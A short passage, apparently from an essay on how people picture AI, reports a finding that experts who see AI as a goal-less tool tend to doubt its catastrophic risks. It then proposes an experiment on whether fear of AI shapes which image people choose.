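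Field also found that experts who expect future AI to be a tool without goals of its own tend to believe that people can always switch it off and that others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. The image of a tool could have led them to these beliefs, or the beliefs could have made the image attractive.

A second, smaller experiment could test whether fear of AI also leads people to the images. Half the participants would read alarming facts about AI and the other half would read facts about its benefits, both written dryly and without imagery. Both groups would then choose the image that suits AI best from a list that includes the tool, the child, the possessed child and the enemy. If those who read the alarming facts chose the possessed child more often, that would show that people can come to the image because they are already afraid.
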